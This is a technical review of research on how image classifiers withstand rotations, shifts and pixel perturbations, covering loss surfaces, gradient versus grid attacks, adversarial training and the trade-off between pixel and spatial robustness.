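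Wani and colleagues found that vision-language models did not become more stable with size. Their changes to the images included rotations, shifts, scaling and misleading text placed over the image. At least one change altered the answer on 37.6% of images for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 47.6% for the 4-billion version and 39.7% for the 8-billion version. For Gemma-3, the figure rose from 47.1% with 4 billion parameters to 67.1% with 12 billion. Larger models may be more likely to follow misleading text, so these totals don't show how size affects sensitivity to rotations and shifts alone.

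## Measurements of the loss surface, and why gradient ascent falls short

Gradient ascent works well only if going uphill from a random starting point usually leads to a high loss. To check this for rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues kept the network and image fixed, varied the angle and horizontal shift within the standard limits, and plotted the cross-entropy loss as a surface. Each point on the plot requires one forward pass and no gradients.

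The paper plots the loss surface for one randomly chosen picture from each dataset in the main text and for four from each in the appendix. The surfaces have many peaks, most of them low, so an attacker who climbs the nearest one often stops at a transformed picture that the network still classifies correctly. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope gives the attacker little guidance.

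The plots leave out the vertical shift. A point that looks like a peak may have higher loss nearby in that third direction, so the plots can overstate how often an attacker gets stuck. They also cover only a few images, without a count of the peaks.

The flat regions come partly from cross-entropy. Its slope is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, so for the same change in the network's scores, the slope is 5,000 times smaller at a probability of 0.9999 than at 0.5. An attacker whose step length depends on the slope barely moves there. The difference between two raw scores, which ManiFool follows, doesn't flatten in this way.

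### Scattered errors and lucky draws

Engstrom and colleagues also mapped the rotation angles at which each network fails on 50 random pictures. Each picture has its own row, with errors marked in red along the range of angles. The errors fall in scattered intervals, so a network can be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 14 and right again at 20. Testing only the largest rotations would therefore miss some errors.

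An invented example shows why random draws do well on such a surface. Suppose a picture fools the network only when rotated between 20 and 26 degrees, and gradient ascent reaches those angles from any start between 17 and 29 degrees. From any other start, it climbs to a lower peak that doesn't fool the network. If the allowed rotations span 60 degrees, gradient ascent from a random start succeeds 20% of the time, twice as often as a single random draw. But at least one of ten random draws succeeds 65% of the time, with a fraction of the computation.

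Real errors often cover more of the attack space than that. Dividing the error rate under one random transform by the error rate under the grid roughly estimates the fraction of the space that fools the network, averaged over the pictures for which some transform in the grid fools it. That fraction is about 40% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 8% for the MNIST one.

MNIST digits vary widely around the average. Ten draws catch most of the digits that fail at a fifth or more of the grid points. These digits are about a tenth of the total and account for about a third of the errors that ten draws find. The other errors come from digits that fail at fewer grid points, and ten draws miss many of those digits.

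### A result that low peaks don't explain

Low peaks in the loss explain why gradient ascent misses the worst transform, but not why it did no better than a random transform on CIFAR-10. Even ascent to a low peak should increase the loss, sometimes enough to make the network misclassify the image. Accuracy should therefore be lower after gradient ascent than under a random transform. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was slightly higher, so the steps apparently did not reliably increase the loss.

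This could happen if the surface has bumps narrower than a step, so that the slope at one point is a poor predictor of the loss at the next. A programming error could also be the cause, but a general fault in the code is unlikely because the same attack worked on a CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-case pixel perturbations. It lowered that network's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58% under a random transform.

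Both CIFAR-10 attacks used three parameters and bilinear sampling on networks of the same type, so the difference must come largely from what the networks learned. Training against pixel perturbations penalises abrupt responses to small pixel changes, which may also smooth the loss along rotations and shifts. The pattern doesn't hold on MNIST, though, where gradient ascent lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 14 percentage points and the pixel-trained network's by only 7.

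### Only three directions to move in

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having so few parameters makes the peaks a serious obstacle. With more parameters, the attacker is more likely to have a way up from a flat point, because a peak has to curve downwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat point would be a peak with probability 1/8 for three parameters and 1/2³⁰⁷² for the pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture. Real directions aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the idea.

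Results for pixel attacks fit this argument. Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which different peaks of the loss had similar heights, so it mattered little which peak the attacker reached. But they didn't test the explanation by adding parameters to their own attack.

*Joint Adversarial Training* comes closer to such a test. Its attack moves each pixel separately by up to 0.3 pixels, which takes 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture. Twenty gradient steps lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to zero on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, and from 97.2% to 7.3% on photos of house numbers. The paper calls first-order attacks "fairly effective", in contrast to the failure that Engstrom and colleagues reported.

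The two findings are compatible. The displacement attack has far more parameters, but it also moves each pixel much less than a rotation does. A 30-degree rotation moves the edge of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 8 pixels, far enough to cross many bumps in the loss, whereas a displacement of 0.3 pixels may cross none. The experiment changed both the number of parameters and the distance, so it can't show which change made the gradient useful.

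### Slopes that hold for less than a pixel

Bilinear slopes depend only on adjacent pixels, so they can become inaccurate after a movement of less than a pixel. Jiang and colleagues examined how this affects image alignment, in which a program adjusts a transform until one picture matches another.

One test used the central two-thirds of a photo as the target, placed the sampling window at other positions in the photo, and mapped the direction in which the gradient would move the window from each position. Every arrow on the map should have pointed to the centre. With bilinear sampling, many arrows further from the centre pointed elsewhere, especially in the most detailed part of the photo.

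Their alternative estimates the slope from a wider area:

1. For each output pixel, choose eight random points nearby, typically about one output pixel away.
2. Transform these points and find their brightness in the original by bilinear sampling.
3. Fit a flat plane to the brightness values by least squares.
4. Use the slope of the plane in place of the bilinear derivative.

With this method, the arrows pointed to the centre from further away. Jiang and colleagues ran 80 alignments from random starting transforms that combined rotation, shift and stretching. The wider slopes gave clearly better results, even when the output had the same resolution as the original. The advantage was largest on natural photos. Widening the area further helped the program align images from more distant starting points, but made the final alignment less precise.

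An attacker faces a similar problem, but the loss comes from a classifier, not from comparing two pictures directly. The step sizes also suggest that local slopes can't be the whole explanation. A 0.3-degree step moves a sampling point at the side of a 299-pixel ImageNet photo by 0.8 pixels, so many slopes are no longer valid after one step. At the side of a CIFAR-10 picture, the same step moves the point by only 0.08 pixels, so the slopes should stay valid for several steps. Yet gradient ascent gained almost nothing on either dataset.

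### Layers that skip positions

The network can also add bumps to the loss surface. A convolutional layer tests for a small pattern at every position in the picture, and a strided layer keeps the response at only some positions, such as every second one. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows how this makes the output fluctuate when the picture moves.

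The table shows one pattern moving one pixel at a time. A sharp detector responds with 1 only when the pattern is exactly under it. A broad detector also responds with 0.5 when the pattern is one pixel to either side. The network adds up the responses.

| Position of the pattern | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp detector, all positions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharp detector, even positions only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
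| Broad detector, even positions only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The flicker in the second row is aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, the kept positions contain all the information only if they are at least twice as frequent as the fastest variation in the responses. The sharp detector's responses vary too quickly to meet this condition. Azulay and Weiss prove that when the condition holds, the sum does not change with the shift.

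The strides of a network's layers multiply to give a combined stride. Azulay and Weiss put this at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts. They cite a 2019 result by Zhang that a network's prediction stays the same when the shift is a multiple of the combined stride.

They also used 1,000 ImageNet photos to measure how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's answer. They tested two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries. Moving the cropping window by one pixel changed the answer for 6% and 14% of photos. When they shrank each photo and placed it on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the answer for 20% and 29%. These networks rarely see small photos on black backgrounds, which may explain the higher rates.

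The black-background test moves the photo by a whole pixel, so the pixel values don't need to be interpolated again. The changes in the network's answer must therefore come from the network itself, not from bilinear sampling. To find out where in the network they arise, Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the output of different layers. These classifiers' answers changed less than 5% of the time with early layers and more often with deeper ones.

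A rotation moves different parts of the image by different amounts. Azulay and Weiss extend their argument to such smooth transformations by treating each part as having its own small shift. The responses of many detectors can then fluctuate at different angles, which would produce a bumpy loss surface like the one Engstrom and colleagues plotted.

Aliasing is a plausible source of the bumps, but these experiments don't show how much it contributes to the failure of gradient ascent. Azulay and Weiss measured changes in the networks' outputs, not the success of gradient attacks, and Engstrom and colleagues didn't compare networks with and without strided layers. Repeating the loss plots on an anti-aliased network, which blurs its responses before discarding positions, would be a more direct test. The better result on the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network also suggests that strides alone don't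 determine the outcome, since training affects how sharp the detectors are.

### Why bounded slopes still allow many peaks

Wang and colleagues prove that a geometric transform with bilinear sampling has bounded derivatives. The horizontal slope of an output pixel is a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, neither difference can exceed 1, so neither can their average, and the same is true vertically. A sampling point can also move only so fast as a parameter changes, because the picture has a finite size. The chain rule combines these limits into a bound for every parameter.

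The bound limits how steep the surface is, but the surface can still change direction many times. Suppose the loss can change by at most 1 per degree. A peak that rises 0.5 above the valleys on either side needs at least half a degree to go up and half a degree to come down, so 60 such peaks fit into a range of 60 degrees. The transform's bound also does not cover the network, which can turn a small change in the picture into a large change in the loss.

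A global search can use such a limit however many peaks the surface has, and GeoRobust's results suggest that the surface also has larger-scale structure. GeoRobust lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 46% using rotation and shifts, with about 1,190 queries per photo, while 6,000 random draws lowered it to 51%. A directed search would not be expected to beat random draws if the loss at one point were unrelated to the loss nearby. However, the test appears to use only 100 photos, so the difference may be only five photos.

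### The claim that extra parameters smooth the surface

In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin argue that the bumps largely disappear if the attacker can also bend the picture. Their integrated attack combines six affine parameters with a separate displacement for each pixel. In the notation used earlier, output pixel $i$ draws from

$$\begin{bmatrix}u_i\\v_i\end{bmatrix}=A\begin{bmatrix}u'_i\\v'_i\\1\end{bmatrix}+f_i,$$

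where $A$ is the affine matrix and $f_i$ is the pixel's own displacement. Each gradient step updates both parts together, with separate step sizes, and clips them to their limits.

A good argument for this approach is that a low peak in the three rotation and shift parameters need not be a peak once thousands of other directions are available, because a slight bend may raise the loss further. The extra freedom also can't lower the highest loss the attacker could reach, since the displacements can always be set to zero. The success of the displacement attack in *Joint Adversarial Training* fits this argument. The failure of gradient ascent on three parameters may therefore not matter to an attacker who is allowed to bend the picture.

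Sun, Li and Lin support the claim by plotting the loss before and after the attack. The surface looks regular from a distance. It is bowl-shaped close to the starting point and forms a rounded hill around the transform the attack finds. They conclude that the integrated attack has "largely alleviated" the problem that Engstrom and colleagues described.

The plots use filter normalisation, which draws a function of many variables as a surface over two directions, scaled to match the size of the parameters. Sun, Li and Lin vary all the affine and displacement parameters together, so moving along either axis changes the affine transform and bends the picture at the same time. The plots therefore don't show the loss against angle and shift. The loss may rise smoothly only because stronger bending scrambles the picture more.

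The shapes of the loss surface are also inconclusive. We would expect a bowl around the start if the network classifies the original picture confidently and most changes make it less confident. The rounded hill is even weaker evidence, because any smooth peak looks like a hill up close, including the low peaks that trap gradient ascent.

When every displacement is zero, the loss as a function of rotation and shift is unchanged, so it has the same peaks. The extra parameters can let an attacker get around those peaks, but only by bending the image, which a rotation-translation attack doesn't allow.

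Sun, Li and Lin also didn't compare their attack with a grid search, so their results can't show how close it comes to the worst transform. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy averaged 57% under their gradient attack on affine parameters and 9% under their gradient attack on displacements, over runs of 3 to 15 steps. The affine attack may have done worse partly because its runs were short. It starts from the unaltered picture and needs ten steps to reach a 30-degree rotation. On MNIST, the averages were much closer, at 17% and 14%, so gradient ascent on affine parameters can greatly reduce accuracy when it can also stretch and scale the digit.

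### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to restart gradient ascent from several random points, but this takes a lot of computation. If every run did no better than one random draw, as on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, ten restarts would find about as many errors as ten draws, but would need 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes instead of ten forward passes. Even on the pixel-trained network, where the gradient helped, one run lowered accuracy only to 33%, while ten draws lowered it to 19%. Engstrom and colleagues did not report results with restarts.

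A better use of the gradient is to start gradient ascent from the best of ten random draws. This should help most with images that are misclassified in a narrow region close to a draw with a fairly high loss. Engstrom and colleagues did not test this combination either.

A different optimiser may not fix the problem. Theau and Ducoffe (2026) found in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* that APGD, a stronger version of gradient ascent, got stuck in local optima on an aircraft-landing system. It did not beat random search even when it had only the roll angle to choose.

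The wider slopes of Jiang and colleagues would deal with the sampler's short range, but they tested the method on alignment and classification, not on attacks. It ran at 67% of the speed of bilinear sampling in the forward pass and 40% in the backward pass. This slowdown would matter little to an attacker if the classifier took up most of the running time. The method didn't improve classification on MNIST, where both samplers led to an error rate of 1.4%. It also can't remove bumps in the loss surface that arise inside the network.

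An attacker could smooth out both kinds of bump by measuring the loss a few degrees or pixels to either side of the current point and estimating the slope from the difference. The distance between the measurements would have to be larger than the bumps but smaller than the region of errors, and the best distance could vary from image to image.

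## Experiments and theory on networks trained against pixel perturbations

The usual defence against pixel attacks is pixel-adversarial training. At every training step, the developer attacks the current pictures and then trains the network on the attacked versions, with their correct labels. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(x+\Delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

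Developers approximate the inner maximum, which is the pixel attack, with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is gradient ascent with signed, clipped steps, applied here to the pixel values instead of the angle and shifts. With ten attack steps per picture, each training step needs eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The trained network keeps its answer on many pictures when an attacker changes thousands of pixel values slightly, but this does not guarantee that it will keep its answer when a picture is rotated.

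### Accuracy under rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran their attacks on two networks trained against pixel perturbations, again limiting rotations to 30 degrees and translations to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random transform | Gradient ascent | Worst of 10 random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
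| CIFAR-10 | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |

On MNIST, pixel training made the network much more vulnerable. Under the grid attack, it classified 1% of digits correctly, compared with 26% for the ordinary network. The extra damage came from shifts. The worst shift alone lowered its accuracy to 34%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network, while the worst rotation alone left both at about 70%.

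On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained network was slightly more accurate under the grid than the ordinary network, at 6.0% compared with 2.8%, although it was 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Of the pictures each network classified correctly when unaltered, the pixel-trained network still classified 7.5% correctly under the worst transform and the ordinary network 3.0%, both too low to be useful. Against rotations alone, the two networks' shares were almost the same, at 26% and 27%.

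Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison with other networks and 1,000 test pictures per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the difference was in the same direction, with accuracy under the grid of 5.9% for the ordinary network and about 9% (calculated from the averages they report) for the pixel-trained one. Their MNIST results don't reproduce the large drop, because their ordinary network already scored 0% under the grid and pixel training couldn't lower that. The MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues averages its final responses over all positions in the picture, which may explain why the ordinary version was unusually resistant to shifts.

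For ImageNet, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues contains one pixel-adversarially trained network, a version of Inception v3. Its accuracy under combined rotation, shifts and scaling was 30.6%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version. It was also more accurate on unaltered photos (75.0% compared with 73.6%), which accounts for more than half of the 2.4-point gap under attack. If the sample was 500 photos, that gap is 12 photos. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings no significant improvement.

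Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to pixel perturbations and robustness to rotations and translations as "largely orthogonal", meaning that gains in one don't carry over to the other. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures fit that description well. The MNIST network is an exception, because training it against pixel perturbations made it less robust to rotations and translations.

### Why gradient ascent does better on CIFAR-10

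On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent produced 63% of grid search's reduction in accuracy for the network trained against pixel perturbations, compared with 33% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the share was lower for the network trained against pixel perturbations, at 18% compared with 27%.

Smoother gradients are a plausible reason for the CIFAR-10 result, though Engstrom and colleagues did not test it. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the worst pixel perturbation raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. Pixel training therefore pushes that sum down. The slope that a rotation-translation attacker follows is built from the same derivatives, so it obeys

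$$\Big|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial t_k}\Big|\le\Big(\sum_i|g_i|\Big)\,\max_i\Big|\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial t_k}\Big|.$$

An attacker who takes steps of fixed length benefits from a gradient that still points the right way after each step, not from a smaller gradient alone. One rotation step moves a sampling point at the side of a CIFAR-10 picture by only 0.08 pixels, so the step exceeds the usual pixel limit there only if neighbouring pixels differ by more than a third of the full brightness range. The changes between consecutive steps therefore stay mostly within the range that pixel training makes harmless, which leaves less room for narrow bumps in the loss between them. The weak point of this argument is that training smooths the loss around upright pictures, while the attacker searches mostly around rotated ones.

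Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of their pixel-trained MNIST network had learned to threshold its input, which could explain the opposite result on that dataset. Almost all the layer's filters had tiny weights, and the remaining three responded only to pixels brighter than about 0.3 or 0.7. This is an effective defence when the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3, because a black pixel can never pass the threshold. It also hides the gradient. A black pixel has no effect through these filters until its brightness passes 0.3, so the loss behaves like a step.

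Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make a network look robust when it isn't. Tramèr and Boneh tested the same network with perturbations limited by straight-line distance instead of by the largest change to any one pixel. The network kept 78% accuracy against PGD but only 14% against an attack that uses no gradients. Sliding a digit sideways also brightens black pixels next to its strokes, so gradient ascent on angle and shifts may stall for the same reason, while random draws and the grid get past regions where the loss is flat.

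### A trade-off under gradient attacks

Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, Sun, Li and Lin conclude that there is a "fundamental" conflict between robustness to pixel perturbations and robustness to affine transforms. They trained networks with PGD and then attacked them by gradient ascent on the six affine parameters. On CIFAR-10, the average score over runs of different lengths was 57.3% for the ordinary network and 18.9% for the PGD-trained one. The score also dropped from 49.7% to 21.7% on Caltech-256, a collection of object photos, and from 16.7% to 12.8% on MNIST.

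Their attack uses only the gradient, with at most 15 steps on CIFAR-10, where training against pixel perturbations makes gradient ascent more effective. The next table lists their CIFAR-10 result with the others, in per cent.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | Pixel-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, six parameters (Sun, Li and Lin) | 57.3 | 18.9 |
| Gradient ascent, three parameters (Engstrom and colleagues) | 62.7 | 33.2 |
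| Worst of 10 random (Engstrom and colleagues) | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| Grid (Engstrom and colleagues) | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Grid (Tramèr and Boneh) | 5.9 | about 9 |

With pixel training, the CIFAR-10 network does much worse under both gradient attacks, about the same under ten random draws, and slightly better under both grid searches. Most likely, pixel training made the network's existing errors easier to find with a gradient but didn't make it worse at handling rotations. Sun, Li and Lin allow more kinds of distortion than rotation and shift, so pixel training may still make networks less robust to their attacks. They would need a search without gradients to show this.

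Sun, Li and Lin also offer an explanation based on saliency maps, which show how strongly the network's score for the correct label depends on each pixel. The score depended mainly on a few pixels around the object's outline in pixel-trained networks, and on much of the picture in networks trained on affine transforms. They suggest that affine-trained networks have to store more locations because the object may appear in any of them. The maps show that the two kinds of training produce different networks, but not that a single network can't resist both attacks.

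### Why bending behaves differently

Sun, Li and Lin found the opposite effect for attacks that bend the picture by displacing each pixel separately. Training against pixel perturbations raised the score under these attacks from 9% to 72% on CIFAR-10, from 14% to 38% on MNIST and from 35% to 88% on Caltech-256.

The small size of the displacements can explain much of this. The CIFAR-10 attack takes at most 15 steps of 0.001, or about a quarter of a pixel if the coordinates run from −1 to 1. Moving a sampling point that far changes its brightness by a quarter of the difference between neighbouring pixels. The change stays within the usual pixel limit if those pixels differ by less than about 0.13. Slight bending is therefore largely a pixel perturbation, so training against pixel perturbations covers it but does not cover a 30-degree rotation.

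More recent results also suggest that pixel training can protect against bending, but that training on bending gives little protection against pixel perturbations. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations kept 43% accuracy under the bending attack of Xiao and colleagues. A network trained on bending kept 70% under that attack but only 1.5% under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The type of pixel training also matters, since a network trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations kept only 5% under bending.

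Training against pixel perturbations doesn't make a network immune to bending of the image either. *Joint Adversarial Training* reports that displacements of up to half a pixel considerably lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. A single gradient step reduced accuracy significantly, and further steps reduced it more.

### A theorem about constructed data

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for one simple kind of artificial data, a trade-off between pixel and spatial robustness is unavoidable. Each "picture" is a list of $d+1$ numbers, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers follow normal distributions:

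$$x_0\sim\mathcal N(y,\ \alpha^{-2}),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\ 1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $d=200$, the strong value $x_0$ has a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign usually indicates the label. Each weak value has a mean of +0.14 or −0.14 and a standard deviation of 1, so one alone is almost useless, but the sum of 200 of them is also a good guide to the label.

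The pixel attacker may change every number by up to $2\eta$, or 0.28 here. The spatial attacker may rearrange the numbers so that $x_0$ ends up in any of $N$ positions. Tramèr and Boneh suggest $N=49$ as a match for shifts of up to 3 whole pixels, since there are 7 × 7 of them. Writing $R$ for a classifier's error rate under the worst permitted change, the theorem states that every classifier $f$ satisfies

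$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{pixel}}(f)+R_{\text{spatial}}(f)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-O\big(1/\sqrt N\big).$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the spatial attacker gains more positions. In the limit, no classifier does better on average than one that gives every picture the same label. Two simple classifiers illustrate the difficulty, with $d=200$, $\alpha=2$ and $N=49$:

| Classifier | Error under pixel attack | Error under spatial attack |
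|---|---|---|
| Uses the sign of $x_0$ | under 8% | almost 100% |
| Adds up the values that the spatial attacker can't reach | about 96% | under 5% |

The proof shows that the two attackers can turn pictures with opposite labels into pictures that no classifier can tell apart:

1. Start with a picture labelled +1. The pixel attacker subtracts $2\eta$ from every weak value, which moves their average from $+\eta$ to $-\eta$. The strong value still fits the label +1, but the weak values now fit −1.
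2. Start with a picture labelled −1. The spatial attacker moves its strong value to a random one of the $N$ positions. The weak values vary so widely that the newcomer hardly stands out, and the difference from a list of purely weak values shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.
3. Among so many scattered values, there is nearly always one that could pass for the strong value of a +1 picture. The attacker moves such a value into the strong position. This picture, too, now has a strong value that fits +1 and weak values that fit −1.
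4. Both procedures give almost the same distribution, but the correct labels are opposite. Whenever a classifier is right about one, it is wrong about the other, so its two accuracies add up to little more than 100%.

For the numbers in the table, Tramèr and Boneh estimate by simulation that the average error can't fall below about 42.5%.

The model's crucial assumption is that the weak values are independent and interchangeable. Rearranging them therefore changes nothing, and nothing around the strong value reveals where it has moved. In a photo, when an eye moves three pixels, the rest of the face moves with it, and a network can learn to recognise the eye in its new place. The model also represents a rotation, which moves every pixel in a coordinated way, as a swap of a few numbers. It sets the limit on pixel changes at exactly the size that turns the weak values into those of the other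 label.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. People can recognise a dog in a photo that is slightly noisy or slightly tilted, so real photos must contain information that survives both attacks. The theorem still shows how robustness to one attack can conflict with robustness to the other, because a feature that is hard to change by adjusting brightness may be easy to move out of position.

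### Does invariance weaken pixel robustness?

Conversely, training or designing a network to handle rotations and shifts might make it weaker against pixel attacks. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Each of the two classes contains a single picture, a white dot on grey in one and a black dot on grey in the other. Grey pixels have the value 0, white +1 and black −1.

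A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If it doesn't have to be invariant to shifts, it can put all its weight on the dot's own pixel, and an attacker has to change that pixel by a full unit to reach the decision boundary. Singla and colleagues prove that if the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is, with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other, it can separate the classes only by their overall brightness. In a 28 by 28 image, the attacker can then make an invisible change, darkening each of the 784 pixels by 0.0013, to bring the total brightness from 1 to 0.

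The straight-line distance between the two classes shrinks from 2 to $2/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. In this example, it shrinks by a factor of 28. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide convolutional network behaves the same way on this example, and they find the same pattern in a real network.

They also found signs of the effect on ordinary datasets. Fully connected networks, which have no built-in shift invariance, withstood pixel attacks better than shift-invariant convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Reducing a convolutional network's invariance made it more robust. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNets were less robust than transformers and other networks with less shift invariance. Those networks differ in many other ways, so varying the invariance of one design gives better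 evidence than comparing designs.

Rotations may have a similar effect. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) proves a trade-off between spatial and pixel robustness in a simple statistical model and reports one in trained networks. An earlier version, *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), tested how pixel robustness changes as training on transformed pictures makes a network more invariant, and how invariance changes as pixel training makes it more robust. According to Singla and colleagues' summary of the first test, networks that became more invariant to rotation became less robust to pixel attacks. This was true even of group-equivariant networks, which are designed so that their internal responses turn with the picture.

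The transforms in that earlier version are random, whereas Sun, Li and Lin disagree with Engstrom and colleagues about the worst transform. Random and worst-case transforms can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Engstrom and colleagues' results for random transforms fit a trade-off on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a random transform lowered the pixel-trained network's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the ordinary network's by 5. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the pixel-trained network's accuracy by 22 points and the ordinary network's by 32.

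The usual pixel limits also make it hard to check whether spatial training lowers pixel robustness. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under pixel attack, but ordinary networks did too, so any difference could appear only under weaker attacks. The evidence therefore supports only the claims that more invariance can lower resistance to small pixel changes and that pixel training doesn't reliably lower worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts.

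### Training on both kinds of attack

Training one network on both attacks tests the trade-off more directly. For each training picture, Tramèr and Boneh generated a pixel perturbation and picked the worst of ten random rotations and translations. One version of the training averaged the two losses, and the other used only the higher one. They tested the networks with PGD and a grid of rotations and translations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "both attacks" counts only pictures that the network classified correctly under each attack separately.

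| Training | MNIST, average | MNIST, both attacks | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations only | 45.8 | 0.2 | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts only | 47.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| Both, average loss | 87.3 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 65.2 |
| Both, higher loss | 87.6 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 65.7 |
| Target without a trade-off | 93.0 | 91.4 | 76.8 | 71.0 |

The last row combines the results of the two specialised networks, as if a single network could match each of them on its own attack. Joint training fell short of that target by about 4 to 8 percentage points. This is a real loss, which Tramèr and Boneh read as confirmation of the trade-off, but it is small next to the gain over either specialised network. It is also far smaller than the loss in their constructed data, where the average accuracy can't exceed about 57.5% with 49 positions. The jointly trained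 networks averaged 87% on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10.

Part of the shortfall may come from the training method. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they had learned to withstand both attacks there, but this robustness did not fully carry over to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that a rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 picture has black areas along its border, so a simple program could send such pictures to the network trained on rotations and all others to the pixel-trained one. This would reach the target for the average, but their networks did not learn to do it.

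Sun, Li and Lin train on unaltered pictures and on pictures altered by PGD, bending and affine transforms. Averaging the losses can let the strongest attack dominate, so their Pareto adversarial training recalculates the weight of each loss at every step to keep the weighted losses close to each other. A setting $r$ fixes how much the attacks count compared with the unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the method scored 52% under PGD, 80% under bending and 66% under affine transforms. Equal weights gave 50%, 80% and 65%, so Pareto training gained at most 2 percentage points on any attack.

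These scores leave out the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. In a second test with stronger pixel perturbations, one network scored 82% under bending although it classified only 56% of unaltered pictures correctly. That is possible only if the score counts just the pictures that the network gets right before the attack. The choice affects the ranking. Sun, Li and Lin's best network in that test, with $r=4.0$, had an unaltered accuracy of 72%. The one with $r=3.5$ had 83%. Multiplying each score by the unaltered accuracy gives the share of all pictures that survive:

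| Setting | PGD | Bending | Affine transforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r=4.0$ | 45% | 58% | 43% |
| $r=3.5$ | 44% | 66% | 55% |

$r=3.5$ is clearly better by this measure. The affine column still comes from short gradient attacks, so a grid search would probably lower its values for both.

Kamath and colleagues propose a curriculum that starts training with mild spatial and pixel perturbations and gradually makes them harder. *Joint Adversarial Training* bends each training image and also changes its pixels, and reports better robustness to each perturbation and to the two combined. The bending is slight, so this result doesn't extend to rotations of 30 degrees.

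### Attacks that combine rotation with pixel changes

An attacker doesn't have to choose between the two methods. The natural order is to transform the picture first and then add the pixel perturbation,

$$x'=T(x;t)+\Delta,\qquad t\in S,\quad \|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

because a perturbation added before the rotation would be blurred by the bilinear sampling. Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD at several pixel limits with either random transforms or a grid. The damage was roughly additive. If a pixel attack alone lowered a network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the worst transform alone by 30, additive damage would mean a loss of about 50. This fits their view that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. If both attacks succeeded on the same pictures for the same reason, combining them would add much less.

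That attacker can use the full limits of both attacks, so some extra damage is unsurprising. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a more restricted attacker, who may use a fraction $\beta$ of the usual limits on angle and shifts and $1-\beta$ of the usual pixel limit. With $\beta=0.5$, for example, the limits are 15 degrees for rotations, 1.5 pixels for shifts and half of $\varepsilon$ for the pixel attack. They drew random transforms within the reduced limits, ran the reduced pixel attack on each and kept the worst result.

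| Dataset | Accuracy when the attacker picks one method | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.7% | 56.0% |

The attacks targeted the networks trained on the higher of the two losses. On CIFAR-10, mixing an $\ell_\infty$ pixel perturbation with one that has a limit on the sum of all changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

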